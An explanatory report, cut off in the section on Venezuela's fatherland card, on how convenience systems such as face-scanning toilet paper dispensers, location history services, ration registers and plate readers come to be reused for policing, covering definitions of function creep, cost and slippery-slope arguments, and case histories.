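# How low-stakes convenience systems become infrastructure for policing and control

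## What is function creep, and what counts as a case of it?

Function creep is the spread of a system beyond its original purpose, in steps that hide how much has changed. Scholars of law, technology and surveillance use the term mostly for systems that handle data about people, such as a register, camera network or identity number that the public accepted for one purpose and an authority later uses for another. Some of these systems begin as convenience deployments, introduced to save people or an organisation small amounts of time, money or trouble. They may take payment by face, ration a scarce good, open a gate or cut the electricity bill for streetlights. The worry is that they end up in coercive use, meaning that they are used to identify, track, penalise or restrict people against their will.

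### A toilet paper dispenser in Beijing

In March 2017 the Temple of Heaven, an imperial-era park in Beijing with 30,000 to 40,000 visitors a day, put six face-scanning machines outside its toilets. Visitors had been stuffing free toilet paper into their bags for a decade, and Quartz reported that staff had first tried persuasion and other machines. A visitor took off any hat or sunglasses, looked at a screen for about three seconds and received roughly 60 cm of paper. If the same person returned within nine minutes, the machine dispensed no paper.

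Daily paper use fell by 20% after a two-week trial, according to Naked Security's *Park uses facial recognition to wipe out toilet paper thieves*, and the park spent the saving on two-ply paper. The machines' maker said waste fell by 70%. Press accounts don't explain how either figure was calculated, and total use and waste may not be the same thing. But at busy times the park had to send an extra staff member to teach people, especially the elderly, how to use the machines, and cleaners carried spare paper for emergencies.

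Did the faces reach the police? A park spokesman told Quartz that the machines did not store facial data. That cannot be quite right, since the machines must keep some trace of each face for nine minutes to refuse returning visitors; the Indian news site Udayavani described software that "remembers recent faces". Statements about a similar dispenser in the southern city of Dongguan, which the authorities withdrew in 2020 after complaints, are more exact. Qu, in *Facial recognition toilet paper dispensers in China put on hold*, relayed the city's assurance that the system deleted photos after some time and had no network connection. In Caixin's *Face-Scanning Paper Dispenser Removed From Public Toilet After Backlash* (2020), the manufacturer's deputy manager denied uploading the data or giving it to any third party, and a test report supported the claim that the photos were deleted automatically.

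Apart from the test report, these assurances come from people with an interest in giving them, and the better ones concern Dongguan, not Beijing. Still, none of these accounts describes a dispenser's data reaching the police. Hong Kong Free Press (2017) mentioned the toilets in the same article as a beer festival in Qingdao where face recognition at the gates led to 25 arrests, but these were separate systems. *Shanghai curbs use of facial recognition in public spaces* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2024) lists 2,900 public restrooms among the sites that had stopped mandatory or improper use of the technology. On this evidence, the dispensers made many people uneasy but remained a convenience system.

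### Koops's definition

The law scholar Bert-Jaap Koops noticed that hundreds of publications a year used the term "function creep" but none had analysed it. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as a change in a data-processing system's "proper activity" that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable".

A system's *proper activity* is what it is supposed to do, which is narrower than what it can do. The camera at the Temple of Heaven could have recognised people for many purposes, but its proper activity was to ration paper. *Transformative* means a change in kind. Adding six more dispensers would only have expanded the system, whereas sending visitors' faces to a police station every night would have transformed it, even if that took only a small software update. Koops argues that such a change looks like a continuation of the system's existing use but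 is really a departure from it.

In Koops's account, a change can happen *imperceptibly* even when it is not secret. Function creep differs from ordinary innovation because people do not sufficiently acknowledge that the change is transformative, and so never hold the discussion it calls for. Without that discussion, the change remains *contestable*, or open to challenge. The word "creep" suggests stealth and uncanniness, so using it is an accusation as much as a description. Koops thinks the accusation is useful as a way to demand the missing debate.

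Lawyers can define function creep differently. *Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems* treats it as the redeployment of data or tools without clear legal authority or safeguards, and would have courts examine the original legal basis, the new use, the statutory authorisation and the oversight. This definition and Koops's can give different results when a parliament openly votes to give the police a benefits register. The vote supplies legal authority, so with adequate safeguards this is not function creep under the legal definition. Under Koops's definition, the answer depends on whether the people debating the change recognised how large it was.

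### Is reuse the exception or the rule?

Arif Kornweitz, who studies AI and humanitarian ethics, objects to both definitions' assumption that a system has a settled purpose and only occasionally departs from it. In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Kornweitz argues that designers build face recognition and other algorithmic systems to be repurposed, and that reuse is their "modus operandi". Calling this reuse "creep" presents a routine event as an accident and implies that somebody previously had the system under control. The label also hides the power involved in deciding which use counts as the proper one.

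Kornweitz's main example is the World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations agency that distributes food aid. Its local partners enter recipients' biometric data into a database called SCOPE. In 2019 the agency announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data analytics company with ties to the intelligence sector. The World Food Programme's *Palantir and WFP partner to help transform global humanitarian delivery* gives efficiency as the purpose. Palantir's software would bring together operational data for an agency assisting some 90 million people. Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government might retaliate against them if it came to believe they were collecting data for American agencies. According to WFP, Palantir had no access to the personal data in SCOPE. Kornweitz argues that the mere possibility of such a use still put the workers at risk.

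The concern extended beyond Syria. Responsible Data's *Open Letter to WFP* (2019) warned the agency's director that the agreement with Palantir could damage the agency's reputation and undermine people's rights. The partnership has since grown. Privacy International's *World Food Programme expand Palantir partnership* says the data covers partners, suppliers and transporters, as well as beneficiaries in aggregate form.

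Kornweitz's claim is hard to dispute as a description of the technology, but it gives little help in sorting cases. The Syrian episode shows that people can have good reason to fear a use that has not happened, and that the fear can itself endanger aid work. But if a possible use is enough to count as function creep, almost every database qualifies. The literature already leans towards counting possible uses. *Short- and Long-Term Predicted and Witnessed Consequences of Digital Surveillance*, a review of research on surveillance during the COVID-19 pandemic, counted 30 authors who raised some form of creep and found their discussions largely speculative, based on earlier episodes such as the measures that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. Finding out how often convenience turns into coercion requires counting only uses that took place.

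### What there is to reuse

Four things can pass from the old use to the new one: the data, the equipment, the identifier and people's dependence on the system.

**Data** can serve a new purpose while everything else stays the same. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* gives the example of American prescription monitoring databases, which it says began as a healthcare tool for prescribers. State laws then opened them to law enforcement, and in many jurisdictions they now work as criminal-investigation databases, with the same records.

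The main legal barrier to function creep is purpose limitation. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process them further in ways incompatible with those purposes. Britain kept the rule after leaving the EU. Its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of a family doctor who shares a patient list with a spouse's travel agency so that it can offer holidays to recovering patients, which is an incompatible use. For less obvious cases, the ICO's *Principle (b): Purpose limitation* tells organisations to consider the link between the two purposes, what people would reasonably expect, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect people, and what safeguards exist.

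The rule restricts police use much less than it restricts the travel agent. The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* provides for a list of reuses that count as compatible without any such weighing, and a minister can add to it by regulations that Parliament approves. According to the ICO's March 2026 guidance, the list includes protecting public security and detecting, investigating or preventing crime. An organisation still needs a lawful basis for the reuse, and if it first collected the data by consent, it can rely on the list only where it could not reasonably ask for consent again.

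**Equipment.** An operator can put a camera or a gate to a new use without drawing on old records. Kornweitz mentions that an employer may repurpose systems that control entry to company grounds to track attendance or check for face masks. With face recognition, the important difference is between one-to-one and one-to-many matching, which Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) explains in its report on tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One-to-one matching compares a face with one known face, as when a phone checks that its owner is holding it. One-to-many matching compares an image with a whole database, as when police try to identify a stranger.

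A one-to-many search is likely to produce more wrong matches than a one-to-one check. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, while searching a list of a million people takes a million and should produce about ten wrong matches. The technology is nonetheless closely related. NIST (2019) admits developers to its one-to-many test only after they have shown high accuracy at one-to-one matching. A working face reader may therefore need little more than a connection to a list of faces to become a search tool. The Temple of Heaven machines were already doing a very small one-to-many search, comparing faces against those of recent visitors and, as far as the accounts show, without using names.

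A licence plate reader is a camera with software that records which vehicle passed, where and when. One sighting is enough to open a car park barrier or charge a toll. Thousands of stored sightings from many places form a searchable history of a driver's movements, and the vehicle register connects the plate to an owner.

An **identifier** is anything that shows two records concern the same person, such as a number, card, license plate or face. Even when other offices can't see the original records, they can use the same identifier to start their own files. Once several offices have done so, the files are easy to join. The sociologists Kevin Haggerty and Richard Ericson coined the term "surveillant assemblage" for the combination of formerly separate data systems.

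**Dependence.** If people need a system to eat, travel or obtain documents, whoever can refuse them access can punish them, with or without new data. Dependence also complicates the remedies. The law scholars Stefano Fantin and Plixavra Vogiatzoglou have proposed that when a use may be incompatible with the original purpose, predictive police systems should pause until a human clears it. Kornweitz replies that a halt can hurt people, such as those waiting for documents. The dispensers in Beijing created hardly any dependence because the park kept some ordinary rollers and anyone could bring their own paper.

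### Three tests for a case

This report tests the claim that a running convenience system makes coercive use more likely, chiefly by making it cheaper, because the equipment, data, enrolled users, staff skills and legal powers are already in place. The rival explanation is that an authority intent on policing or restricting people would have done so anyway and simply used the system that was available. A case in which a convenience system was later used for coercion fits both explanations, so it can't show by itself which is right. An example must still pass three tests to count as a case of function creep.

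1. The first purpose was low-stakes: the system offered a small saving or a modest service, and did not exist to catch or restrain anyone.
2. A coercive use came later, and there is evidence that it happened. A capability, a plan or a well-founded fear is not enough.
3. The later use drew on something already installed, whether data, equipment, identifier or dependence. Police who buy their own cameras and mount them beside the old ones do not meet this test.

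San Diego's streetlights are a clear candidate. The city fitted them with cameras as part of a project to save energy, and the police later used them. The Beijing dispensers pass the first test and fail the other two. WFP's work with Palantir fails the second test. The prescription databases pass the second and third, though it is debatable whether a record of people's medicines was ever low-stakes.

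The tests do not require secrecy, which makes them looser than Koops's definition. The state laws that opened prescription records to the police, for example, did so explicitly. A reuse that legislators voted for in public matters as much as one that nobody noticed when the question is whether an installed system makes coercion easier. The visibility of each step is still worth recording separately, because opponents can try to stop a step they can see.

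The first test excludes systems built for control, even when they grow alarmingly. Markus Naarttijärvi, in Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022), traces Swedish powers of preventive surveillance from a 1970s act that covered at most a handful of foreigners awaiting deportation to a 2012 law that gave law enforcement broad access to communications metadata. He accepts the label of creep for this widening, but distinguishes it from what he calls safeguard rollbacks, in which the aim stays much the same and the protections weaken. In 2008, for example, Sweden barred its police from directing its signals intelligence agency's interception of cable traffic, but by 2013 the national police could direct it. These changes are serious, but the powers were coercive from the start, so their growth is not evidence of what convenience systems lead to.

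Welfare systems are harder to classify. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) distinguishes function creep, in which a system does more than its designers intended, from drift, in which an agency keeps its official purpose but its system shifts towards one part of its work, such as from support to control. For example, a benefits office might keep paying benefits while using its software mostly to catch claimants breaking the rules. Such drift meets the tests only if claimants come to face a penalty or restriction that the system did not originally impose.

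The last possibility is a pretext, where the people who commissioned a system wanted the coercive use all along and offered convenience as a cover. This isn't function creep, because there was only one decision and the installed system cannot have made a second one more likely. Direct proof of intentions is rare, so it is more useful to check contracts and dates for what the buyer specified, who paid, who could log in on the opening day, and when the police first asked for access. If a system had both purposes from the outset, only the uses added later can count. At the Temple of Heaven, the history suggests that the aim was to save toilet paper. The park had spent three years testing alternatives, including laser sensors and fingerprint readers, and the supplier ruled out fingerprints because a visitor could claim ten rations with ten fingers.

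## Why does an installed system make coercive use more likely?

A city that already has cameras on its lamp posts can add face recognition for far less than a city that has none. This is the simplest reason to expect an installed system to end up being used coercively, and it applies even if nobody changes their mind about surveillance. The American law professor Eugene Volokh made this argument in his 2003 law review article *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*. He defines a slippery slope as any situation in which decision A, which you might like, materially raises the chance that other people will bring about decision B, which you oppose. In a *cost-lowering slope*, A does this by making B cheaper to carry out.

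### The street-camera example

Volokh imagines a proposal to put video cameras on street lamps to deter and solve crime. In the modest version, the operators soon record over the tapes and do not use face recognition. In the stronger version, they keep the tapes and add face recognition.

The Volokh Conspiracy post *Cost-Lowering Slippery Slopes as Multi-Peaked Preferences Slippery Slopes* breaks down the votes on cameras by group, roughly as follows. If money were no object, 20% of voters would oppose any cameras, 20% would want only plain cameras, and 60% would prefer the stronger version but accept plain cameras. But 30% of the voters in each of the last two groups think cameras are too expensive. That leaves 14% of all voters who will pay only for plain cameras and 42% who will pay for either version.

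| Voters | View | Plain cameras, starting from none | Face recognition, starting from none | Face recognition, once plain cameras are up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | No cameras, or plain ones if they cost less | No | No | No |
| 18% | Cameras cost too much, but if the city has them it should use them fully | No | No | Yes |
| 14% | Plain cameras and nothing more | Yes | No | No |
| 42% | Face recognition, whatever the cost | Yes | Yes | Yes |
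| **In favour** | | **56%** | **42%** | **60%** |

In a hypothetical city, a direct proposal for face recognition fails with 42% of the vote, but a proposal for plain cameras passes with 56%. A few years later, the cameras are up and adding face recognition costs nothing, so the 18% who objected only to the expense now vote for it. It passes with 60%, although no one's opinion of surveillance has changed. A vote to take everything down would then fail, because the same 18% see no point in giving up cameras the city has already bought.

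The 14% who wanted only plain cameras have helped bring about the result they most dislike. If they foresee this and vote no in the first vote, plain cameras get 42% and fail too. Volokh calls this the "slippery slope inefficiency", in which a proposal with majority support loses because some of its supporters fear what will follow.

He gives two exceptions. A constitutional barrier to the second step would let the 14% vote for plain cameras safely, so a right that limits the government can also make modest measures easier to pass. The government could also make the second step expensive, for instance by buying cameras that are incompatible with the technology that step requires. The constitutional barrier seems more durable, since a later government can replace the cameras during routine maintenance.

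The slope depends on the 18% of voters who prefer no cameras to plain ones but, once the money is spent, prefer full surveillance to plain cameras. Without such voters, the slope can disappear. If 30% want no cameras, 40% want plain ones and 30% want face recognition, the middle group can vote with the face-recognition group to install cameras, then with the no-camera group to block face recognition. The example also assumes that the second step is free, but storage, software and staff cost money. If these costs kept just six of the 18 percentage points opposed, face recognition would get 54% of the vote, short of the 55% needed to pass in the blog version.

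Volokh's cameras are a policing tool from the start rather than a convenience system, but the same arithmetic applies to cameras that a city installs for another reason, as San Diego did on its streetlights.

### When is a coercive use worth adopting?

Many reuses never go to a public vote. A police chief or a ministry decides, and the argument then reduces to an inequality. An authority adopts a coercive use when

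*V > S + R + P*

where *V* is the value of the use to the authority, *S* the cost of setting it up, *R* the cost of running it and *P* the political cost, including protest, lawsuits and lost votes. A convenience deployment removes most of *S*, because the equipment is in place and the users have enrolled. It removes part of *R* if the same staff and maintenance contract can serve both uses. Its effect on *P* is less certain. An authority that needs no new money may avoid a debate, but people who accepted a system for one purpose may be angrier when they learn of another.

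An invented example shows how an installed system can make coercive use more likely by lowering its cost. Suppose a town values finding drivers with unpaid fines at $500,000 over five years. A network of licence plate readers would cost $600,000 to build and $150,000 to run, and the town would pay $100,000 to avoid the public quarrel. The total is $850,000, so the town drops the idea. Now suppose the town already has plate readers that open car park barriers. Linking them to the list of unpaid fines would cost $30,000, and the extra staff time would cost $50,000. With the same $100,000 for the quarrel, the total is $180,000, so the town goes ahead.

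The town values the scheme no more than before, so the installed system changes its decision only if that value is between $180,000 and $850,000. A town that valued the scheme at $1 million would have built the network anyway, and one that valued it at $100,000 would not go ahead even with the readers in place. The cost argument and the rival explanation, that a determined authority would have acted regardless, can therefore both be right about different authorities. Deciding which applies in a real case requires knowing how badly the authority wanted the result and what it would have paid without the existing system. Volokh left out case studies of slippery slopes because it is generally so hard to tell whether a first legal change caused a second.

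He suggests that decision-makers ask in advance whether a proposal would give the government more information, tools, experience or legal power, and what each would make easier. Experience is easy to overlook. People often oppose a large scheme because they expect officials to run it badly, and a small scheme that works can remove that objection. If the small scheme fails, it can strengthen the objection.

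### The price of following someone

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the US Supreme Court considered a case in which police had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed it for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were practical, since following someone for weeks took a large team. He gave no figures, but *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014), the best-known attempt to put prices on surveillance, later estimated the costs.

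"Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance" prices an FBI agent at $50 an hour, including benefits. A covert car tail needs five cars, so that one can follow whichever way the target turns. With one agent per car and running costs of $5 an hour for each car, the tail costs $275 an hour. For a GPS tracker, the paper counts four hours of agents' time to fit and remove it, plus a $40 monthly service fee. For phones, it uses the prices carriers charged the police for location data.

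| Method | Per hour, over one day | Per hour, over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert tail with five cars | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| Radio beeper followed by one car | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS tracker | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location, AT&T | $5.21 | $1.19 | $800 |
| Phone location, Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

The estimates leave out the purchase of equipment and the time police spend studying the results. In the inequality, they measure *R* and not *S*. GPS tracking's cost advantage grows with the length of the operation. Soltani, in *The Cost of Surveillance*, describes it as 28 times cheaper than a team of officers, but that ratio is for a single day. Over 28 days, it is 770 times cheaper.

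The phone figures are the closest example of a convenience system being reused. Carriers built their networks to connect calls, customers bought the phones and kept them charged, and the police paid only a fee.

One of Bankston and Soltani's comparisons suggests that cheaper tracking led to more of it. At the time of the *Jones* ruling, the FBI had about 3,000 GPS trackers deployed. Following that many targets covertly with five agents each would have required 15,000 agents, and in 2013 the FBI had 13,785 special agents for all its work. Without GPS trackers, at least some of those targets would not have been tracked.

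Bankston and Soltani proposed that courts treat a new surveillance technique as violating a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth or less of the old one. The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, should then apply, so that the law would restrain police where expense no longer did. The rule fits the Supreme Court's earlier decisions fairly well. The court had let police follow beepers on public roads without a warrant, and using a beeper costs much more than a tenth as much as tailing a suspect by car. A GPS tracker costs far less than a tenth as much as a beeper operation, so the rule would cover it.

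"Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance" acknowledges that its threshold, a tenfold drop in the cost of surveillance, is somewhat arbitrary. Price is also an awkward measure of intrusion, because T-Mobile charged $2,800 for 28 days of location data and Sprint charged $30, though the loss of privacy was much the same.

These figures are old, and the carriers' prices date from 2009. A more recent price comes from Pflugerville, Texas, which had an $87,500 contract with Flock Safety, a company that supplies plate readers to American cities. *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface* (Petrovich, 2026) reports that a resident found 459 outside agencies had run 1.6 million searches of the city's cameras, which shows how many agencies can use equipment that one town has paid for. The contract price works out to about five cents a search, but this figure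 can't extend the 2014 table because the contract and the searches may cover different periods, and a search is not an hour of tracking.

### Legal powers over stored data

Besides lowering the cost of coercion, an installed system can make it more likely because police may be able to demand, under existing powers, the data that a company or office stores. These powers often apply regardless of why the data were collected, as Singapore's police powers did to data from a COVID-19 contact-tracing app.

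Google's Location History is an American example, whose history the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). The service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres, and gave users a timeline of their travels and updates on their commute. More than 500 million people turned it on. In 2016 Google received its first *geofence warrant*, an order to reveal which phones were near a crime scene at a given time. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

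In the case before the court, police were looking for a man who had robbed a credit union in Virginia. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union around the time of the robbery. The police narrowed the list to nine and then to three, and Google supplied the names of those three. One was Okello Chatrie, whom a grand jury later charged with the robbery.

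Location History meets all three tests for function creep because a modest service came first, a coercive use followed, and the police drew on data the service had already collected. The rival explanation is also weaker here than usual. However much the police wanted to identify robbers, they could hardly have made 500 million people carry location recorders. Nor could they have bought the same result at the higher prices in the 2014 table, because agents cannot follow someone retroactively. Stored data can therefore raise the value of a coercive use as well as lower its cost. It is harder to say how much the value rose in this case, since the court noted some uncertainty about how often geofence warrants work.

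An installed system can also widen what the law permits. Volokh's main example is a gun register. A ban on guns would be hard to enforce without one, because American police are not allowed to search every house. If a register exists, a judge might accept a person's registration as sufficient grounds to search that person's home.

Courts can weaken this mechanism by making it legally harder for police to obtain the data. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that police carry out a search under the Fourth Amendment when they obtain a person's Location History, even if the data covers only a short period. The Court left open whether the warrant in Chatrie's case was valid, and it remains unclear whether police can draft a valid geofence warrant at all, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026).

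In July 2025 Google moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for the data. This is close to Volokh's second exception, in which the equipment's design obstructs its use for a second purpose. But the change protects people only from demands made to Google. NC Criminal Law notes that many other apps still collect location data, citing Starbucks, whose privacy notice sets no specific limit on how long it may keep the data.

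### Dependence

Punishing people by refusing them a service they depend on takes less work than fining them. To fine someone, officials have to find them, bring a case and collect the money. To refuse someone at a gate, an official may only have to add a name to a list, because the person will come to the gate on their own, and keeping the penalty in force costs almost nothing.

People who depend on a system also keep supplying data after they learn how their data is used. In *Chatrie*, the government argued that users had chosen to turn on Location History. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that Google had repeatedly prompted users to turn it on and had warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. The court also relied on its earlier description of mobile phones as "indispensable to participation in modern society".

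This mechanism fails where people can get the same thing another way, such as with cash, a paper ticket, a clerk's help or, as at the Temple of Heaven, an ordinary paper roller. A right to a hearing before any refusal would also help, because it would bring back some of the work that the list had saved. Very broad dependence may also give people some protection, because a mistake in a system that everyone uses will anger many voters. But an operator who refuses service to a small, unpopular group runs much less political risk.

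### Habituation

People may also come to accept a system because it already exists. Volokh describes an "is-ought heuristic", in which voters with little time to study a question treat existing law as evidence of what is right. In 1979 the US Supreme Court allowed police to record the numbers dialled from a telephone. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress debated whether to let the government track email addresses and visits to websites. The two sides argued about how closely a web address resembled a phone number, and few people on either side asked whether the 1979 decision had been correct.

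Volokh cites a survey in which support for racial preferences in federal contracting rose from 43% to 57% when interviewers told people that Congress had enacted them. This suggests that a law can change opinion just by existing, though contracting rules differ greatly from cameras. He expects the effect to be stronger where few people hold firm views, the subject seems complicated and the public trusts the institution that made the decision. He calls these conjectures unproven. Surveillance technology often meets the first two conditions, and when it does, habituation would lower *P*.

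But familiarity does not always bring acceptance, and in 2026 several American cities moved to end their use of Flock plate readers. *Fort Wayne City Council rejects Flock camera contract* (Green, 2026) reports that the Indiana city's council voted 8–0 in August to stop using them after weeks of study and public comment. *Wylie is getting 'DeFlocked'* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar vote in Wylie, Texas. Pflugerville cancelled its contract after the outside searches became public. *Council Takes First Step Toward Canceling Flock Contract* (McWhinney, 2026) describes a unanimous committee vote in San Diego to advance a proposal to end that city's contract.

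Police use plate readers of this kind from the start, so these votes can't show how often a convenience system turns coercive. The cities are also a selected group, since a council that renews a contract without dispute gets less news coverage. Still, the votes show that a public can tolerate surveillance equipment for some time and then reject it.

In Volokh's example, the vote to remove the cameras fails because the city has already spent the money. This reasoning applies less well to Fort Wayne and Wylie, whose contracts came up for renewal. Each renewal required new spending, which people could oppose. Voters who care mainly about money therefore have a reason to reconsider cameras that their city rents, but not cameras it has bought outright.

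### What vendors want

Once a company has installed a system, its customer already owns or rents the hardware. If the next function is mostly software, it costs the company little to supply and the customer little to try, so the company has a strong incentive to offer and promote it.

A vendor can also make a system harder to remove. In *My City Canceled Flock's Contract*, Joel Feder (2026) describes how Plymouth cancelled its contract after Flock's cameras wrongly flagged him. A month later the company would not say when it would remove the hardware, and the police chief unplugged the cameras himself.

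In that episode a vendor was slow to remove an old product, which is only weak evidence that vendors create new uses. Demand for new uses can just as well come from the customer. In the San Diego area, a regional police technology agency deployed face recognition on officers' tablets around 2011. After the tablets proved popular, the agency's own staff began to consider running the software on fixed cameras in court buildings and public transport facilities.

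Contracts can weaken the vendor's influence. A city can list the permitted functions, require a council vote before anyone enables another, and set a date for removal with a penalty for delay. Plymouth's experience also suggests making sure that the city can turn the equipment off without the company's help.

### Buying without a policy vote

In *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement*, Catherine Crump (2016) uses the San Diego tablets and two other cases to explain how American police acquire surveillance technology without a real decision by elected representatives. The money usually comes from a federal grant. Between 2003 and 2014, two homeland security programmes alone awarded more than $18 billion to states and cities. Only part of that paid for surveillance, and few programmes record how much. The programmes in Crump's three cases did not require elected local officials to approve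 the purchases.

Seattle's council authorised the police chief to accept about $3.6 million to train emergency workers to respond to terrorism. The police spent about $82,500 of federal grant money on a surveillance drone. Council members learned of the drone from the press in 2012, and one later recalled being told, "oh, you approved it two years ago". San Diego's regional agency began its face recognition programme with a $418,000 federal grant in 2007. The public did not hear about it until 2013, when 25 law enforcement agencies were using it.

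A grant changes two terms of the inequality. It takes the set-up cost off the local budget, and because nobody has to ask local taxpayers for the money, opponents lose the occasion when they would normally speak up. The same can happen with an installed convenience system. If a new function arrives through a software update or a small change to a maintenance contract, a council may never consider it as a question of policy.

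Crump warns against drawing causal conclusions from her cases. She chose them because journalists or campaigners had exposed a purchase and left enough documents to study, so they can't show how common the practice is or what would have happened without the grants. Most of the equipment was for police use from the start, but Oakland comes closer to function creep. The city used a federal port security grant to plan a centre that would link its existing cameras and sensors, combining data it had first collected for different purposes.

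One remedy is to require a council vote before city agencies deploy surveillance technology. Seattle did this in 2013, after the drone affair, with an ordinance that also requires agencies to explain how they will collect, keep, use and share the data. Seattle's earlier history suggests that such rules need careful drafting. The council had barred certain funds from paying for cameras in parks, so the police paid for them with other money.

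Even a well-drafted rule can't make a council pay attention. Oakland's staff voluntarily did much of what Seattle now requires. They told the council before applying for the grant and presented the project at an open hearing, but the council's review lasted two minutes. After a public outcry, the council asked a group of citizens to write a privacy policy for the centre, which Crump considers the most successful part of the story. She doubts that many other cities could copy it, because few have so many activists willing to spend their evenings in meetings.

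## How did ration and benefit registers come to serve other ends?

Most people have little reason to keep their details in a government register up to date unless they depend on it for food. Britain, India and Venezuela have each linked an identity register to access to food, and each register then acquired other uses. Since 2025, US immigration authorities have sought records that people supplied to get health cover or pay their taxes.

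### Britain's wartime identity card

UK Parliament's *National Registration Act, 1939* created a register of everyone in the United Kingdom and introduced identity cards. The Act became law on 5 September, two days after Britain entered the Second World War. According to Islington Education Library Service's *World War II Identity Card*, the register held the information that officials needed to issue ration books, evacuate children and call adults up for service.

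In *Identity cards in Britain*, the historian Jon Agar calls Britain's register of 1915–1919 a failure and its successor a partial success, which he credits to officials having studied what went wrong the first time. They gave the second register what he calls "parasitic vitality" by tying it to rationing. Even people who disliked identity cards could hardly ignore it, because they needed ration books.

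The need for ration books brought people onto the register even when they had reason to avoid it. According to *The 1939 National Identity Card*, a significant number of mothers in some areas left their sons off the register to keep them out of the forces, but came forward later when they realised the boys needed ration books. Rationing made the register more complete, though not always more accurate, since anyone who registered twice could get two ration books. This was a serious offence, but The National Archives notes that some people thought it worth the risk.

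Officials had planned to use the register for conscription, security and rationing. By 1950, according to a commonly repeated count, 39 government agencies were using it. From the start, the police could require people to show the card on the spot or bring it to a police station within two days. After the war, they used that same power differently. The Labour government kept the scheme, despite misgivings on its own side. According to Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation, the Labour minister Aneurin Bevan told the House of Commons in 1947 that people should be able to move about without a policeman demanding proof of identity.

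In December 1950 a policeman stopped Clarence Willcock, a Liberal activist, for speeding and asked for his identity card. Willcock refused. The magistrates convicted him but gave him an absolute discharge, which carries no punishment, and he appealed. In *Clarence Henry Willcock v Muckle* (1951), seven judges decided that the National Registration Act was still in force because only a specific government order could end it. But Lord Goddard, the Lord Chief Justice, approved of the discharge. He said Parliament had passed the Act for security purposes and that demanding the card from "all and sundry" was "wholly unreasonable".

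Willcock therefore lost, and the police kept their power. Ministers later abolished the card. Stewart (2006), in *Identity cards and the ghost of Mr Willcock*, recounts that the Commons cheered when the health minister, Harry Crookshank, announced its end on 21 February 1952. The case may have helped, but it is hard to say how much, because a Conservative government had replaced Labour in the meantime. Food rationing continued without the card until 1954.

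The data also stayed in use afterwards. Agar notes that officials copied the wartime register to make the central register of the National Health Service. A register created partly to find soldiers ended up helping to run a health service, so reuse doesn't always lead towards coercion.

### India's Aadhaar number

In 2010, the Indian government began issuing Aadhaar, a unique 12-digit number tied to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. The government justified it mainly as a way to get subsidised grain and other welfare benefits to the right person and to stop anyone from claiming twice under different names.

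India's Aadhaar number can be used to tell a billion people apart reliably, which makes it useful to almost everyone who keeps records. The government went on to require it for bank accounts, mobile phones and income tax. In September 2018 India's Supreme Court upheld its use for welfare and tax but struck down the requirements for bank accounts and phones. It also struck down the part of section 57 of the Aadhaar Act that had let private companies use the number under a contract.

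Parliament loosened that limit in 2019, when it allowed banks and phone companies to use Aadhaar again for customers who volunteered it. New rules in January 2025 went further. In *Aadhaar Authentication expanded to government and private entities* (2025), the government's press office, PIB, lists online shopping, travel, tourism, hospitality and health among the services that could benefit. Companies must first get the central government's approval through a process set up by the rules, according to Mondaq. The exam-coaching site PWOnlyIAS says in its summary, *Aadhaar Authentication for Good Governance Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025), that the change directly contradicts the 2018 judgment. The government can answer that the court objected to private use without a proper law behind it, and that Parliament has since passed one.

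A hotel that confirms a guest's identity isn't coercing anyone, and the check is one-to-one matching. The 2025 rules matter here because they add places where people may come to need the number, which increases the harm of losing it.

Police access to Aadhaar data, by contrast, has narrowed. In 2014 a court in Goa ordered the Aadhaar authority to give investigators biometric data for a rape case, but the Supreme Court halted the transfer. The Aadhaar Act of 2016 then barred the authority from sharing fingerprints and iris scans for any reason. A court can still order it to release other identity details and the log of a person's identity checks. The Act also allows disclosure for national security, though the 2018 judgment narrowed that power. Police could still learn a good deal from a log of where someone has used their number, and more as hotels and travel companies join the system.

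The best-measured harm from Aadhaar occurred when it was used for its original purpose. The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar worked with the state of Jharkhand as it introduced fingerprint checks in ration shops. They randomly chose which of 132 sub-districts, home to some 15 million recipients, would get the checks first. Because the choice was random, comparing these places with the rest shows the effect of the checks.

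The checks did not reduce how much grain went missing. They made collecting rations slightly more costly for the average household, and households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card lost about 10% of the value of their benefits. The state later used the transaction records to cut deliveries to shops that should still have had grain in stock. Losses to theft then fell sharply, but so did the benefits households received. The timing of this second change was not random, so the evidence for its effects is weaker.

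The Jharkhand study is evidence of error rather than coercive use, since nobody set out to punish these families. But it quantifies how a failed identity check can deprive people of food, and an official who wanted to cut someone off on purpose could use the same check.

### Venezuela's fatherland card

President Nicolás Maduro's government introduced the Carnet de la Patria, or "fatherland card", in January 2017, during severe food shortages. The card carries a code that officials can scan, and the government has used it to hand out cash bonuses and boxes of subsidised food.

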